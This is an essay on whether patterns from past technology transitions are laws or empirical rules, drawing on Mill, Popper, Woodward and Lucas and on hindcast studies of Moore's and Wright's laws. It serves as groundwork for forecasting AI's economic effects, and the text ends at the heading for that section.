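# Are the regularities of past technology transitions laws or empirical rules, and what can they tell us about AI?

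## What separates a law from an empirical rule

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from patterns in earlier technologies. The price of computing fell for decades at a fairly steady percentage rate. Products such as the telephone spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few households lacked one. Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive. Economists, historians and AI researchers have argued from patterns like these, but they disagree about how soon and how suddenly AI will change society.

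How strongly a past regularity supports a prediction depends on whether it is a law, an empirical rule or a trend. A law is a generalisation that holds in any period or place where its stated conditions are met. An empirical rule is a regularity that people have observed without fully knowing its causes, so they do not know where it will stop holding. A trend is a statement that something has changed in a certain direction over a certain period, and by itself it implies nothing about the future.

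Take a forecast that Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sketched in an online debate about predicting the distant future. The critical essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* reproduces it. If Moore's law continued, Daniel wrote, we could say how many dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain, and in how many years. (Moore's law, in its general form, is the rule that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year.)

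Daniel left the numbers blank. Suppose that hardware with a brain's computing power costs a million dollars today and that its price halves every two years. In ten years the price would halve five times, falling to 1/32 of a million dollars, or about $31,000. This conclusion requires a reason to expect the price to keep halving. Even if it did, we couldn't infer from a rule about prices whether the hardware would do what a brain does.

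### Mill on causes and their arrangement

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked what entitles us to rely on a regularity in any field, from chemistry to geology. He distinguished laws of causation from "empirical laws", which are regularities that observers have confirmed but nobody has yet derived from the laws of the causes behind them. This report calls these empirical rules.

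Mill distrusted empirical laws because we cannot tell whether they hold in places we have not observed. A regularity that results wholly from one cause holds as widely as the laws of that cause, except where something counteracts it. But a regularity may also result from several causes that happen to stand in a certain arrangement, which Mill called a collocation. It then holds wherever the same arrangement exists, and we cannot work out from any law where that is. For example, coal beds on earth had been found only on certain kinds of strata. We may not infer that coal on the moon would rest on the same strata, because the order of the layers depends on how the earth happened to form. With an empirical law, we do not know whether such an arrangement is involved or, if one is, what it is, so we cannot check whether it exists in a new place.

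Mill concluded that we may accept empirical laws only within the limits of "time, place, and circumstance" in which people have observed them. For technology, circumstance matters most, because something new can put a forecast outside those limits even within the same country and decade. A very smooth record doesn't make it much safer to go beyond them. Mill gave the example of a kaleidoscope, in which a random heap of coloured glass makes a regular pattern. Causes combined in no order can produce orderly effects, provided that each cause works steadily.

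Mill trusted some empirical laws more than others. The stages in an animal's life follow a fixed order, and although no stage may cause the next, they presumably all have a common cause, so we can trust that order fairly far. The order of strata in the ground has no apparent common cause, and Mill trusted it much less. A forecaster who can say even roughly why a pattern exists is therefore better placed than one who has only the curve.

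Mill thought there were two ways to show that a regularity is more than an empirical rule. One is to compare cases that are alike in every respect but one, as an experiment does (his Method of Difference). The other is to derive the regularity from known laws of its causes. He thought it insufficient to collect many cases in which something happened and look for what they share (his Method of Agreement). Most of the study of past technologies relies on the Method of Agreement, and historians cannot run experiments such as repeating the 1890s without the electric motor.

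A further difficulty is that the same effect may have different causes in different cases, which Mill called the plurality of causes. An S-shaped adoption curve can arise because buyers hear about a product from earlier buyers, or because a falling price brings poorer households into the market. Fifty such curves may therefore have different causes, and if they do, we cannot infer from them what will make the next one bend, or when.

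Forecasts can still be justified. According to a later chapter of the *Logic*, people can extend derivative laws beyond experience, so long as the new cases are adjacent to the old ones. If a price has halved twenty times, one more halving by the same manufacturing methods looks like an adjacent case, but five more that need a new kind of chip do not.

### Popper on laws that change and trends that last

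A century after Mill, the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea that history has laws of its own in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a series of articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. He used "historicism" to mean the view that the social sciences exist to predict history and can do so by finding the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends beneath it. He dedicated the book to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in laws of historical destiny. His main target was Marxism, but his reasoning applies to much else.

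Section 26 of the book discusses the claim that generalisations about society hold only for a particular period, with one set for feudal economies, say, and another for early industrial ones. *Popper on Historicism and Marxism* (2018) records that Popper accepted that many regularities of social life may belong to our own period only. He denied that this sets the social sciences apart. No one infers from the differences between Greenland and Crete that physics has no laws covering both. Physicists cannot be certain that their laws hold in every region and epoch either, yet they do not add "during the present cosmological period" to each law.

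Popper argued against adding a caveat, even out of modesty, that a law may change, because a law that changed could explain nothing. If laws could change, no law would account for the change, and we would have to treat it as a kind of miracle. Worse, whenever a prediction failed, its author could reply that the law had changed since, and nobody would ever have to revise a theory. So when a regularity breaks, the scientist's job is to look for a wider one that covers both the old behaviour and the new.

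The force with which two electrons repel each other may have changed as the early universe cooled through a critical temperature. *Laws of nature change* (2013) sets out one reading, in which more fundamental laws explain why that temperature is critical and how the new behaviour arises. On this reading no law changed, and the old statement about the force was never a law. Whether this is the right reading of the physics remains open. The same reasoning can be applied when a price stops falling at its old rate. Saying that the law has changed doesn't explain why. If we find that the price fell only while engineers could shrink a certain component, and that they no longer can, we have found the condition that was missing from the rule.

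In section 27, Popper distinguishes trends from laws on logical grounds. A law is a universal statement that something never happens under certain conditions. A statement about a trend is only a claim that a quantity rose or fell in some place over some period. A population may grow for centuries and then begin to shrink within a few decades without breaking any law.

Popper added that the evolution of life, or of human society, is a single process, so we cannot test a supposed law of its development on a second instance. In his example, watching one caterpillar, however carefully, would not help us predict that it will become a butterfly. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* applies this concern to a supposed law of increasing technological complexity. Confirming examples are easy to find, but it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the law.

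The uniqueness of history is a stronger objection to some regularities than to others, so it is not a reason to reject them all. It is a strong objection to generalisations about the growth of the world economy, since there has been only one world economy. It is a weaker objection to a rule about how prices fall or how products spread, because there have been many products and a researcher can test the rule on those that were not used to find it.

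People do sometimes predict without any "if", as when astronomers announce the date of an eclipse. An equation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives Popper's account of how they manage it:

[C.P. + E.S.] = U.P.

A conditional prediction (C.P.) has the form "if X takes place, Y will take place", and the astronomer derives it from laws. An existential statement (E.S.) says that X holds. Together they yield an unconditional prophecy (U.P.) that Y will take place. For long-range forecasts, this method needs a system that is isolated, stationary and repetitive. The solar system very nearly meets all three conditions, but human society meets none of them. Daniel's forecast keeps its "if", so it is not a prophecy. A reader who drops the "if" and predicts a specific year needs both the conditional prediction and the existential statement, and a price chart contains neither.

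In section 28 Popper softened the contrast between laws and trends. Sometimes, he said, we can explain a trend by laws together with the particular conditions on which they act. He explained the snapping of a thread in the same way. Threads of that structure can carry only one pound (a law), and someone hung two pounds on this one (an initial condition). A trend explained this way persists only while its conditions persist. Marx, for instance, saw a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, but Popper observed that we should hardly expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He recommended trying to imagine the conditions under which a favourite trend would disappear, which any forecaster can do. He thought historicists could not do it, and he called this failing a poverty of imagination.

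He named Mill among those who treated trends as if they depended on no conditions. This seems inconsistent with Mill's chapter on empirical laws, where his reason for caution is that such laws depend on unknown arrangements. Perhaps Mill forgot his own warning when he wrote about society, but the two agree that trends depend on conditions. Jordan (1963) drew the practical conclusion in *Philosophy and Ideology* that even when we know some of the conditions of a trend, we can never be sure that we have considered them all, and so we cannot say how long it will last.

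### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Popper also had a separate argument, which he considered a proper refutation, that we cannot predict the course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he argued, and we cannot predict by scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow. The argument depends on the second premise, which he thought almost obvious, because if we could know today what we will first discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it today. To prove it, he argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and neither can a whole society. He credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing, the computing pioneer.

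Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery before it is made. For example, no one in 1900 could have written down the design of the transistor without inventing it. Popper himself said that the argument still leaves room for testing theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. Without this limit, it would rule out most AI forecasting.

Popper's logic does not rule out forecasting the rate or date of discoveries without knowing their content. A forecaster may assign a probability to computing being ten times cheaper in a decade without knowing which invention will make it so. Similarly, a programmer who sets a computer to sort a list can state the maximum number of steps in advance without knowing the order in which the names will come out. But we have no theorem about how long research takes, so we need evidence to judge whether the rate of discovery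 is steady enough to forecast. That evidence will usually be thin when the forecast concerns a single idea that nobody has yet had.

Daniel pressed a related objection. He argued that Popper may be right in some technical sense of "predict", but that people plan around uncertain futures all the time, and that forecasting AI differs from forecasting the climate only in degree. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* answers that the difference is one of kind, because climate scientists rely on physical laws such as those of the greenhouse effect, while AI forecasters rely only on trends, and trends stop. The reply has some merit. The laws of radiation will still hold in 2100, and nobody can promise that the trend in chip prices will. But a climate forecast for 2100 also depends on a social trend, how much carbon dioxide people will emit, and climate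 scientists handle this by making a separate projection for each emission path. An honest AI forecast may take a similar form, though far less of it would rest on laws.

In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, published in *Partisan Review*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959) complained that he often could not identify who had held the doctrines Popper attacked. The complaint has some merit. According to *Popper on Historicism and Marxism*, a Russian correspondent asked Marx in 1881 whether her country had to pass through capitalism. Marx declined to apply any law of succession, and wrote in a draft of his answer that everything depended on the historical environment.

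Marcuse's more interesting objection is that a discovery changes history only when society accepts it, which happens when the discovery answers to existing needs and capabilities. He argued that these needs and capabilities appear as observable tendencies, and that predicting history means projecting those tendencies. This corrects Popper's argument as it applies to the spread of technology. Nobody could have foreseen the details of an invention, but once it exists, anyone can study its buyers' incomes and the price of its rivals. However, the objection is not an adequate defence of historical prediction, because projecting a tendency assumes that its conditions will last, and Popper wanted people to justify that assumption.

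### Rules that hold under some changes and fail under others

Most useful generalisations about technology and the economy fall somewhere between strict laws and simple records of past events. For example, economists hold that when the price of a good rises, people buy less of it, other things equal. This is more useful than a record of past sales, but it is not a strict law, because people buy more umbrellas when it rains, even if the price is higher.

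Nobody can list everything that the phrase "other things equal" covers, but without a list, a rule qualified by it may mean only that the rule holds except when it fails. In *When Other Things Aren't Equal* (1995), the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed that a defender of the rule may excuse an exception by citing an interfering factor, provided that the factor also explains something else. Suppose that firms take up AI more slowly than an adoption rule implies, and the rule's defender blames regulation. The excuse is empty if the slow adoption is the only evidence of the regulation's effect, but good if there is separate evidence, such as a difference between firms that the regulation covered and firms that it did not.

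James Woodward, an American philosopher of science, went further in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He asked which changes a generalisation holds under, rather than whether it is a law. He cared most about interventions, in which someone changes one quantity in a way that can affect the other only through the relationship under study. Barometers fall before rain, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain, so that generalisation fails under intervention. The formula for a spring, F = kx, holds under some interventions. Here F is the spring's pull, x is the distance we stretch it, and k is its stiffness. The formula gives the right pull whether we stretch the spring by one centimetre or two, but it fails past the spring's elastic limit. It is still useful to engineers, because they know roughly where that limit lies.

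A relationship may survive every intervention on its own quantities and still break down when a background condition, such as temperature, changes. In later work, Woodward called a relationship stable to the extent that it holds across different background conditions. Stability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which changes are considered. For AI, it is more useful to ask whether the changes it brings fall inside the range over which a rule has held than to ask whether the rule is a law.

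This view keeps what is right in Mill and Popper but drops the suggestion that a rule with limits is no guide at all. The difficulty is that learning the range of a generalisation requires varying the conditions, or finding a place where history varied them, and for many patterns in technology no one has done so. Moore's law, for example, looks the same on a chart whether research spending drives the fall in price or merely accompanies it, but more spending would speed up the fall only in the first case.

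### When people respond to the rule

Unlike springs and planets, people can notice a regularity, act on it, and thereby change the conditions that produced it. The American economist Robert Lucas based his critique of economic forecasting on this point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

One of his cases was the relation between inflation and unemployment. For years, higher inflation had gone together with lower unemployment, and some economists treated the relation as a menu from which governments could choose. A simple version of the theory behind the criticism runs

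u = u* − a(π − πᵉ)

Here u is the unemployment rate, u* is the rate it tends towards when nobody is surprised by inflation, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and a is a positive number. Suppose u* is 5%, a is ½, and expected inflation is 2%. If inflation is 4%, unemployment is 5 − ½(4 − 2) = 4%, so higher inflation does lower unemployment at first. But if the government keeps inflation at 4% on purpose, workers and firms come to expect 4% and set wages accordingly. The term in brackets is then zero, and unemployment returns to 5% with inflation twice as high as before. The old data were accurate, but they came from a period when expectations were stable, and the policy changed those expectations.

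Lucas claimed more generally that the numbers in a forecasting equation depend on the policy in force when economists estimated them, so they may change when the policy does. This fits Woodward's account well, because the equation that uses surprise inflation still holds under the new policy, while the cruder one that uses inflation does not. In Popper's terms, the first equation is the wider generalisation that covers the periods before and after the change.

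Knowing about a rule can also lead people to act in ways that sustain it, which is consistent with the critique. Chip makers planned their research around Moore's law, and a firm that expected its rivals to keep pace had good reason to keep pace itself. Investors who believe a forecast of rapid AI progress may supply the money that makes it come true, while governments that believe it may impose rules that slow progress down. Both responses are among the conditions of the rule, so a forecaster who leaves them out is assuming that people won't act on the forecast.

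### Analogies and the choice of comparison

People usually infer that what happened with electricity will happen with AI because the two are alike, and few claim that AI falls under a law of electrification. What makes an inference from similarity a good one?

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two things from the causal relations within each. An analogy supports a prediction when the features the two things share are the ones that produced the outcome in the known case, and no known difference between them is likely to prevent it. The number of similarities hardly matters. AI and electricity both have uses in nearly every industry, need enormous capital, and have alarmed the public. But if electricity raised productivity late because owners had to redesign their factories around it, then whether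 to expect a similar delay with AI depends on whether firms will have to redesign their work to a comparable extent. A delay is less likely if AI systems fit into existing jobs or do the redesigning themselves.

To avoid relying on a single comparison, a forecaster can count how often an outcome occurred across a whole class of past cases, called the reference class. Choosing that class is a notorious problem. In *The Logic of Chance*, the Victorian logician John Venn imagined that most Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while most people with consumption benefit from it. An Englishman with consumption belongs to both classes, so the two frequencies support opposite predictions about how living there would affect him.

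Like the Englishman, AI can be placed in different classes that lead to different predictions, and it has many such classes. If we group it with technologies that changed whole economies, we expect decades of slow adoption. If we group it with software products, we expect some AI products to reach hundreds of millions of people within months. If we group it with inventions that their champions announced too early, we expect disappointment. AI belongs, or may belong, to each of these classes, so we can't choose between them by checking whether it is a member.

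Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of probability, advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is difficult here because narrower classes have fewer members, which makes their statistics less reliable. Suppose we choose the class of economy-wide technologies and accept three past cases, all with a long delay. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for cases where we begin in complete ignorance, gives the chance of the same outcome next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n trials. With n = 3 that is 4/5, which leaves a one-in-five chance of no long delay. The formula also applies only if the fourth case belongs to the same class as the other three, which is the point in dispute.

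I do not think statistics alone can settle which class of cases to use, and forecasters who present a single base rate (the frequency of an outcome in one class) as the neutral starting point are hiding that choice.

It is better to pick classes by the causes that plausibly matter, try several, and report how much the answers vary. A researcher can also test the method with a hindcast, by applying it to a past case using only the data available beforehand and comparing the forecast with what happened.

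### Two definitions and four questions

Debates about AI often use two terms to classify systems, and both terms tend to suggest a reference class, meaning a set of past cases to compare AI with. The first, transformative AI, has an influential definition that Holden Karnofsky wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in 2016. It covers AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. The definition concerns only effects, and leaves open how the system works, whether it resembles a human mind, and how long the change takes.

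A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea to economics in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), and steam power and electricity are the standard examples. AI could be a general-purpose technology without being transformative if it spread everywhere but raised output only modestly. Calling AI a general-purpose technology also does not establish that it will share electricity's delay, because the definition does not include a delay. That would require evidence that the three defining features, or something else the two technologies have in common, cause the delay.

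Anyone who wants to carry a pattern from an earlier technology over to AI therefore has four questions to answer.

To test a regularity, we need to specify exactly what was regular. "Computing got cheaper" is a different claim from "the price of a given computation halved every two years from one date to another", and only the second can fail in a way we can learn from.

Knowing what causes a pattern gives us at least a rough idea of its limits. Without a known cause, we can rely on the pattern only within the limits Mill described, which are the times, places and circumstances in which it has been observed.

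We can test a regularity by checking how accurate the forecasts made from it were. Forecasts published before the outcome count most, because a curve drawn afterwards can always be made to fit.

The hardest of the four questions is whether the pattern's conditions hold for AI. The answer may well differ for different parts of the same pattern. For example, the conditions for falling prices might hold while those for slow adoption do not.

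## Falling costs: Moore's law and Wright's law

Falling cost is the most thoroughly tested of the regularities that forecasters borrow from past technologies. They describe it with either Moore's law, in which cost falls over time, or Wright's law, in which cost falls as cumulative production grows.

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, pointed out in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling about every year. Ten years later he changed the period to two years. He was counting components, not dollars. But smaller transistors also worked faster and cost less per computation, and other researchers went on to find steady percentage falls in the cost of products that had nothing to do with computers. The general form of the law is

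p(t) = p₀e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, p(t) is the cost t years later, e is about 2.718, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when cost falls. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to μ = −0.105.

The other version is older. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported in 1936 that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as a factory built more of them. His law is

Y = aX^b

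where Y is the cost of a unit, X is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the cost falls by the fraction 1 − 2^b, which engineers call the learning rate. Early studies put b near −0.33, a learning rate of about 20%. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs about $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51. Each doubling takes twice as much production as the last, so a factory with constant yearly output will see its costs fall more and more slowly.

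Engineers still plan with this formula. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to parts of fusion plants such as magnets and lasers. Nobody has yet run a commercial fusion plant, so planners have no production record from which to estimate b and must borrow or assume a value. The standard sensibly treats learning as a source of uncertainty in the final cost, but in Mill's terms, its users are extending the rule beyond the circumstances in which anyone has observed it.

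The two laws look like rival theories, one about time and one about effort. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that they coincide when production grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, so that X = X₀e^(rt). Solving for time gives t = ln(X/X₀)/r, and putting this into Moore's law gives

p = p₀(X/X₀)^(μ/r)

This is Wright's law with b = μ/r. For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated μ at −0.121 and r at 0.318, which gives b = −0.38. They found the same value when they compared costs with production directly. It implies a learning rate of 23%.

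With data like these, nobody can tell whether time or production brought the cost down. The two laws' forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If solar production suddenly began to grow faster, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the old rate under Moore's.

### How the laws did in hindcasts

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. The researchers took each past date in turn and forecast later costs using only the data up to that date. They measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so a forecast of double the true cost counted as badly as a forecast of half.

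Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula that used yearly instead of cumulative production, and two that combined several of these variables. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law did nearly as well. The formula with yearly production did worse over short horizons, and Moore's law did somewhat worse over long ones. One of the combined formulas, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they left it out of the final ranking. With such short records, an extra variable mostly lets a formula fit chance variation in the data.

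Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, and for Wright's law they used the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has. Even so, it did only slightly better than Moore's law, and the two usually erred in the same direction on the same technology. This is because Wright's law is based on cumulative production, and a bad year for sales reduces that total much less, in proportion, than it reduces yearly output. When production grows about 10% a year, by their approximation, the growth of cumulative production has only about 5% of the variance of the growth of yearly production. Cumulative production therefore grows at a nearly steady rate, so knowing it adds little to a forecast based on time alone.

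These results deserve some caution. Farmer worked on both studies, and they drew on much the same database, so they don't confirm each other independently. Many of the series came from researchers studying experience curves, who had reason to choose products that showed one. In an earlier test, Alberth (2008) found Wright's law vastly better than a time trend, and Lafond and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement.

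### The size of the forecast error

A forecast of a single number is of little use without some idea of how wrong it may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out by treating Moore's law as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, and n(t) is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the yearly volatility. Shocks have a lasting effect in this model. If a shortage of materials pushes up the price of solar modules, next year's forecast starts from the higher price instead of returning to the old trend line.

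Suppose we want to forecast the cost τ years ahead. We do not know the true drift, so we estimate it by averaging the last m yearly changes, and call the estimate μ̂. Our forecast is y(t) + μ̂τ. The actual outcome will be y(t) + μτ plus the sum of the τ shocks still to come. The error is the difference:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + sum of τ future shocks

Each shock has variance K², so τ independent shocks together have variance τK². The average of m past changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying the mistake in the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so we can add the two variances:

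variance of error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket represents uncertainty from future random shocks, which more data cannot reduce. The τ²/m represents uncertainty about the true rate, which shrinks as the record gets longer but grows with the square of the forecast horizon. It becomes the larger of the two when we forecast more years ahead than there are yearly changes in the record.

Suppose a technology costs $100 today and has become 10% cheaper each year, on average, over 33 years. Suppose also that K is 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's figure for solar modules. The central forecast for ten years from now is $100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about $35. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 10²/33) = 0.293, so the standard deviation is 0.54. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side, which is 1.06 in logarithms. Dividing and multiplying $35 by e^1.06, or about 2.9, gives a range in dollars of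 $12 to $101.

So after a third of a century of steady improvement, we can't quite rule out that the technology will cost as much in ten years as it does now. With only five yearly changes in the data, the range would be $7 to $174, even if we knew K exactly. Forecasts are much better for a less volatile technology. The cost of low-density polyethylene, a common plastic, also fell about 10% a year over 17 years of data, but with a volatility of only 0.06. The same calculation gives a range of $22 to $56.

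Even these ranges are too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts, each using six years of data to look up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Shocks were correlated from year to year, with good years tending to follow good years. Allowing for this widens the range in the solar-like example to roughly $8 to $145, with about a 7% chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than it does today.

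Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of this correction to match the errors they had observed, so the good fit afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks. When they instead estimated the correlation for each cost series and averaged the results, they got a lower value, which made the predicted errors too small. There was also some sign that costs fell more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. But longer records improved the forecasts about as much as they should if each technology's costs fall at a fairly stable rate.

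### Coal, solar modules and the choice of technologies

Coal shows that time alone does not make a product cheaper. Its inflation-adjusted price in the United States rose and fell by a factor of about three over 150 years, and Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish its price history from a random walk without drift. By contrast, the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. Since 1980 the price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year.

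One explanation is that coal is a commodity. Miners get better machines, but they also use up the easiest seams. Electricity from coal combines a commodity with a technology, the power station. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik examined the two separately in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). The cost of building the stations fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Even if it started falling again, fuel makes up about 40% of the total cost and would limit how far that total could fall. A typical station already turns about a third of the coal's energy into electricity. Doubling that efficiency would be extremely difficult and would only halve the fuel cost, while the cost of solar modules halves in about seven years.

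Farmer and Lafond's hindcast left out coal and many similar products. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, American maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Their aim of studying technologies that improve was reasonable, but they decided which to keep by using each technology's full record, which a forecaster partway through that period would not have had. The test measures how large the errors are for technologies that improved over the whole period. It is less informative about the risk that a promising technology will stop improving, which is often what an investor or a government most wants to know.

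Among the 53 technologies that remained, the rates differed enormously. The cost of sequencing DNA fell by about 57% a year, that of a transistor by about 39%, and that of American milk by 2%. The technologies share a pattern, a roughly constant percentage fall with random shocks, but each has its own average rate and volatility. So even if we know that a new product will follow Moore's law, we know very little about its future price. We still have to estimate the rate from the product's own record, because nobody has a theory that predicts it.

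Pooling many technologies is still useful because it shows how large the errors in such forecasts usually are, which no single series is long enough to reveal. In the pooled data, technologies whose costs fall faster also tend to have larger shocks, a regularity nobody had predicted. A forecaster who finds a very steep trend should therefore expect larger deviations from it.

The percentages also depend on keeping the unit fixed. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product in every decade, but televisions change. If quality rises while the price stays level, the series will show no progress, and researchers often lack the data to adjust for quality. Even in computing, which has a long record, the rate of improvement has not been constant. Nagy and colleagues note that information technologies improved at an increasing percentage rate over long periods, and infer that Moore's law is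 a reasonable approximation only over shorter spans.

### Does producing more make a product cheaper?

Governments that subsidise a young industry often hope to push it down its experience curve, which works only if producing more causes costs to fall. The correlation between production and falling costs could also arise because lower prices attract buyers, and the economist William Nordhaus showed that ignoring this effect can be badly misleading.

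Suppose that a product gets 5% cheaper each year for reasons unrelated to production, that sales would grow 5% a year at a constant price, and that each 1% cut in price adds 1% to sales. Sales then grow about 10% a year. An analyst who compares cost with cumulative production will find b = −0.05/0.10 = −0.5, a learning rate of 29%, even though production had no effect on cost.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American arms production during the Second World War because buyers there did not respond much to price. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting, and in March 1942 the official criteria for placing contracts put speed of delivery first and left out price. Orders also rose and fell sharply, so cumulative production no longer rose steadily over time. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at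 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped steeply, but the hours of labour per car continued to fall.

They assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience, meaning cumulative production, and how much with a time trend common to all the products.

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of production, time trend held constant | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
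|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products (523 products) | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices (7 branches of the War Department) | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time were thus roughly equally important. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the later journal version, keeps this conclusion.

I put more weight on the labour figures and unit costs than on the contract prices. In the contract data, the effect of experience was not statistically significant once the time trend was included, and it vanished when each branch had its own trend. The estimates also depend on guesses about how much factories had produced before the war. Under other plausible guesses, time tends to account for a larger share of the fall in costs, up to about 70%. "Experience" here covers anything that accumulates with production, including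 research on the product, so we cannot tell from the study whether workers learned by practice or engineers redesigned the assembly line.

It is still the best evidence that Wright's law is partly causal. In Woodward's terms, an intervention on production changed costs, though by less than a simple experience curve would suggest. Leaving out the time trend raises the estimated fall per doubling from 14% to 16% for labour hours, and from 4% to almost 7% for unit costs. A government that relied on the simple curve would therefore expect too much from a subsidy. For some products the subsidy would hardly reduce costs at all, because the effect of experience varied widely between products. The war factories also mass-produced fairly fixed designs, unlike most present-day technologies, which go through many.

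### How the chip industry kept to Moore's law

Chip makers helped to keep Moore's law true by planning around it, and they planned together because the companies involved needed a common date for each new generation of chips. A new generation needs new printing equipment, materials and design software, which come from different companies. A company gains little by being ready two years before the others, and it may lose its customers if it is late.

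From the early 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, published roadmaps that set out what future generations of chips should achieve and when. Committees of engineers listed the advances each generation would need and marked the problems that had no known solution. Suppliers could then direct their research to those problems. The roadmap became international in the late 1990s, and its last edition came out in 2016.

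Physics limited the rates the industry could choose, and Moore had described his trend long before the roadmaps existed. But part of the regularity came from planning among firms, an arrangement Mill would have called a collocation, so we can't assume that another industry without such an arrangement will improve as steadily.

A second regularity ran alongside Moore's law and did end. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described what happens when every dimension of a transistor shrinks in proportion. If each length falls to 0.7 of its old value, twice as many transistors fit into the same area. If designers cut the voltage to 0.7 of its old value as well, each transistor switches about 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power, so the whole chip needs no more power than before. For about three decades, this made computers faster with each generation without making them hotter.

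By the mid-2000s designers could no longer lower the voltage as transistors shrank, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. If the voltage stays the same while the transistors shrink and speed up as before, each one uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and a chip with twice as many of them gives off twice the heat. Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds and began putting several processors on one chip. Programmers then had to divide their programs' work among the processors to get the full benefit.

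Transistor counts kept rising after this. A forecaster in 2000 who extrapolated the number of transistors on a chip would have done well, while one who extrapolated clock speed would have been badly wrong, though both might have said they were relying on Moore's law. Someone who knew Dennard's reasoning could at least have identified falling voltage as the condition to watch.

### When one part of the cost stops falling

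Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, applied these methods to solar and wind power by splitting the cost of electricity into its parts. The price of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar farm have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that much of the progress in turbines came from making them bigger, which also made them harder to install.

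If part of a technology's cost stays constant while the rest falls at a steady rate, the total falls by a smaller percentage each year. Suppose a wind farm costs $100, half for turbines and half for installation, and only the turbines get cheaper, by 4% a year. The total falls by 2% in the first year. After 30 years the turbines cost about $15 and the installation still costs $50, so the total is falling by less than 1% a year, even though the turbines are still getting 4% cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and approach a floor of about $35, while solar power falls to about $8.

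The solar figure comes from Moore's law. Calculating it with Wright's law instead requires an assumption about future production. At present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. If it slows along plausible paths, Wright's law gives a cost of $12 to $15 for solar power in 2050. As growth slows, the two laws may soon give clearly different forecasts. It will then be possible to test them against each other, which the older data did not allow.

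The study is more limited as a test of accuracy. Baumgärtner and Farmer hindcast the differences between countries, and their two-year-ahead forecasts correlated fairly well with the outcomes (0.78 for solar building costs and 0.63 for wind). They did not hindcast the worldwide trends, because two short series would prove nothing, and relied instead on the earlier tests across many technologies. They do report that forecasts from such trends have so far done well for renewables, while the large energy models that inform climate policy used to overestimate future costs by a wide margin. This comparison favours extrapolation over detailed modelling, but it comes from a field where costs happened to keep falling.

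### From falling costs to forecasts about AI

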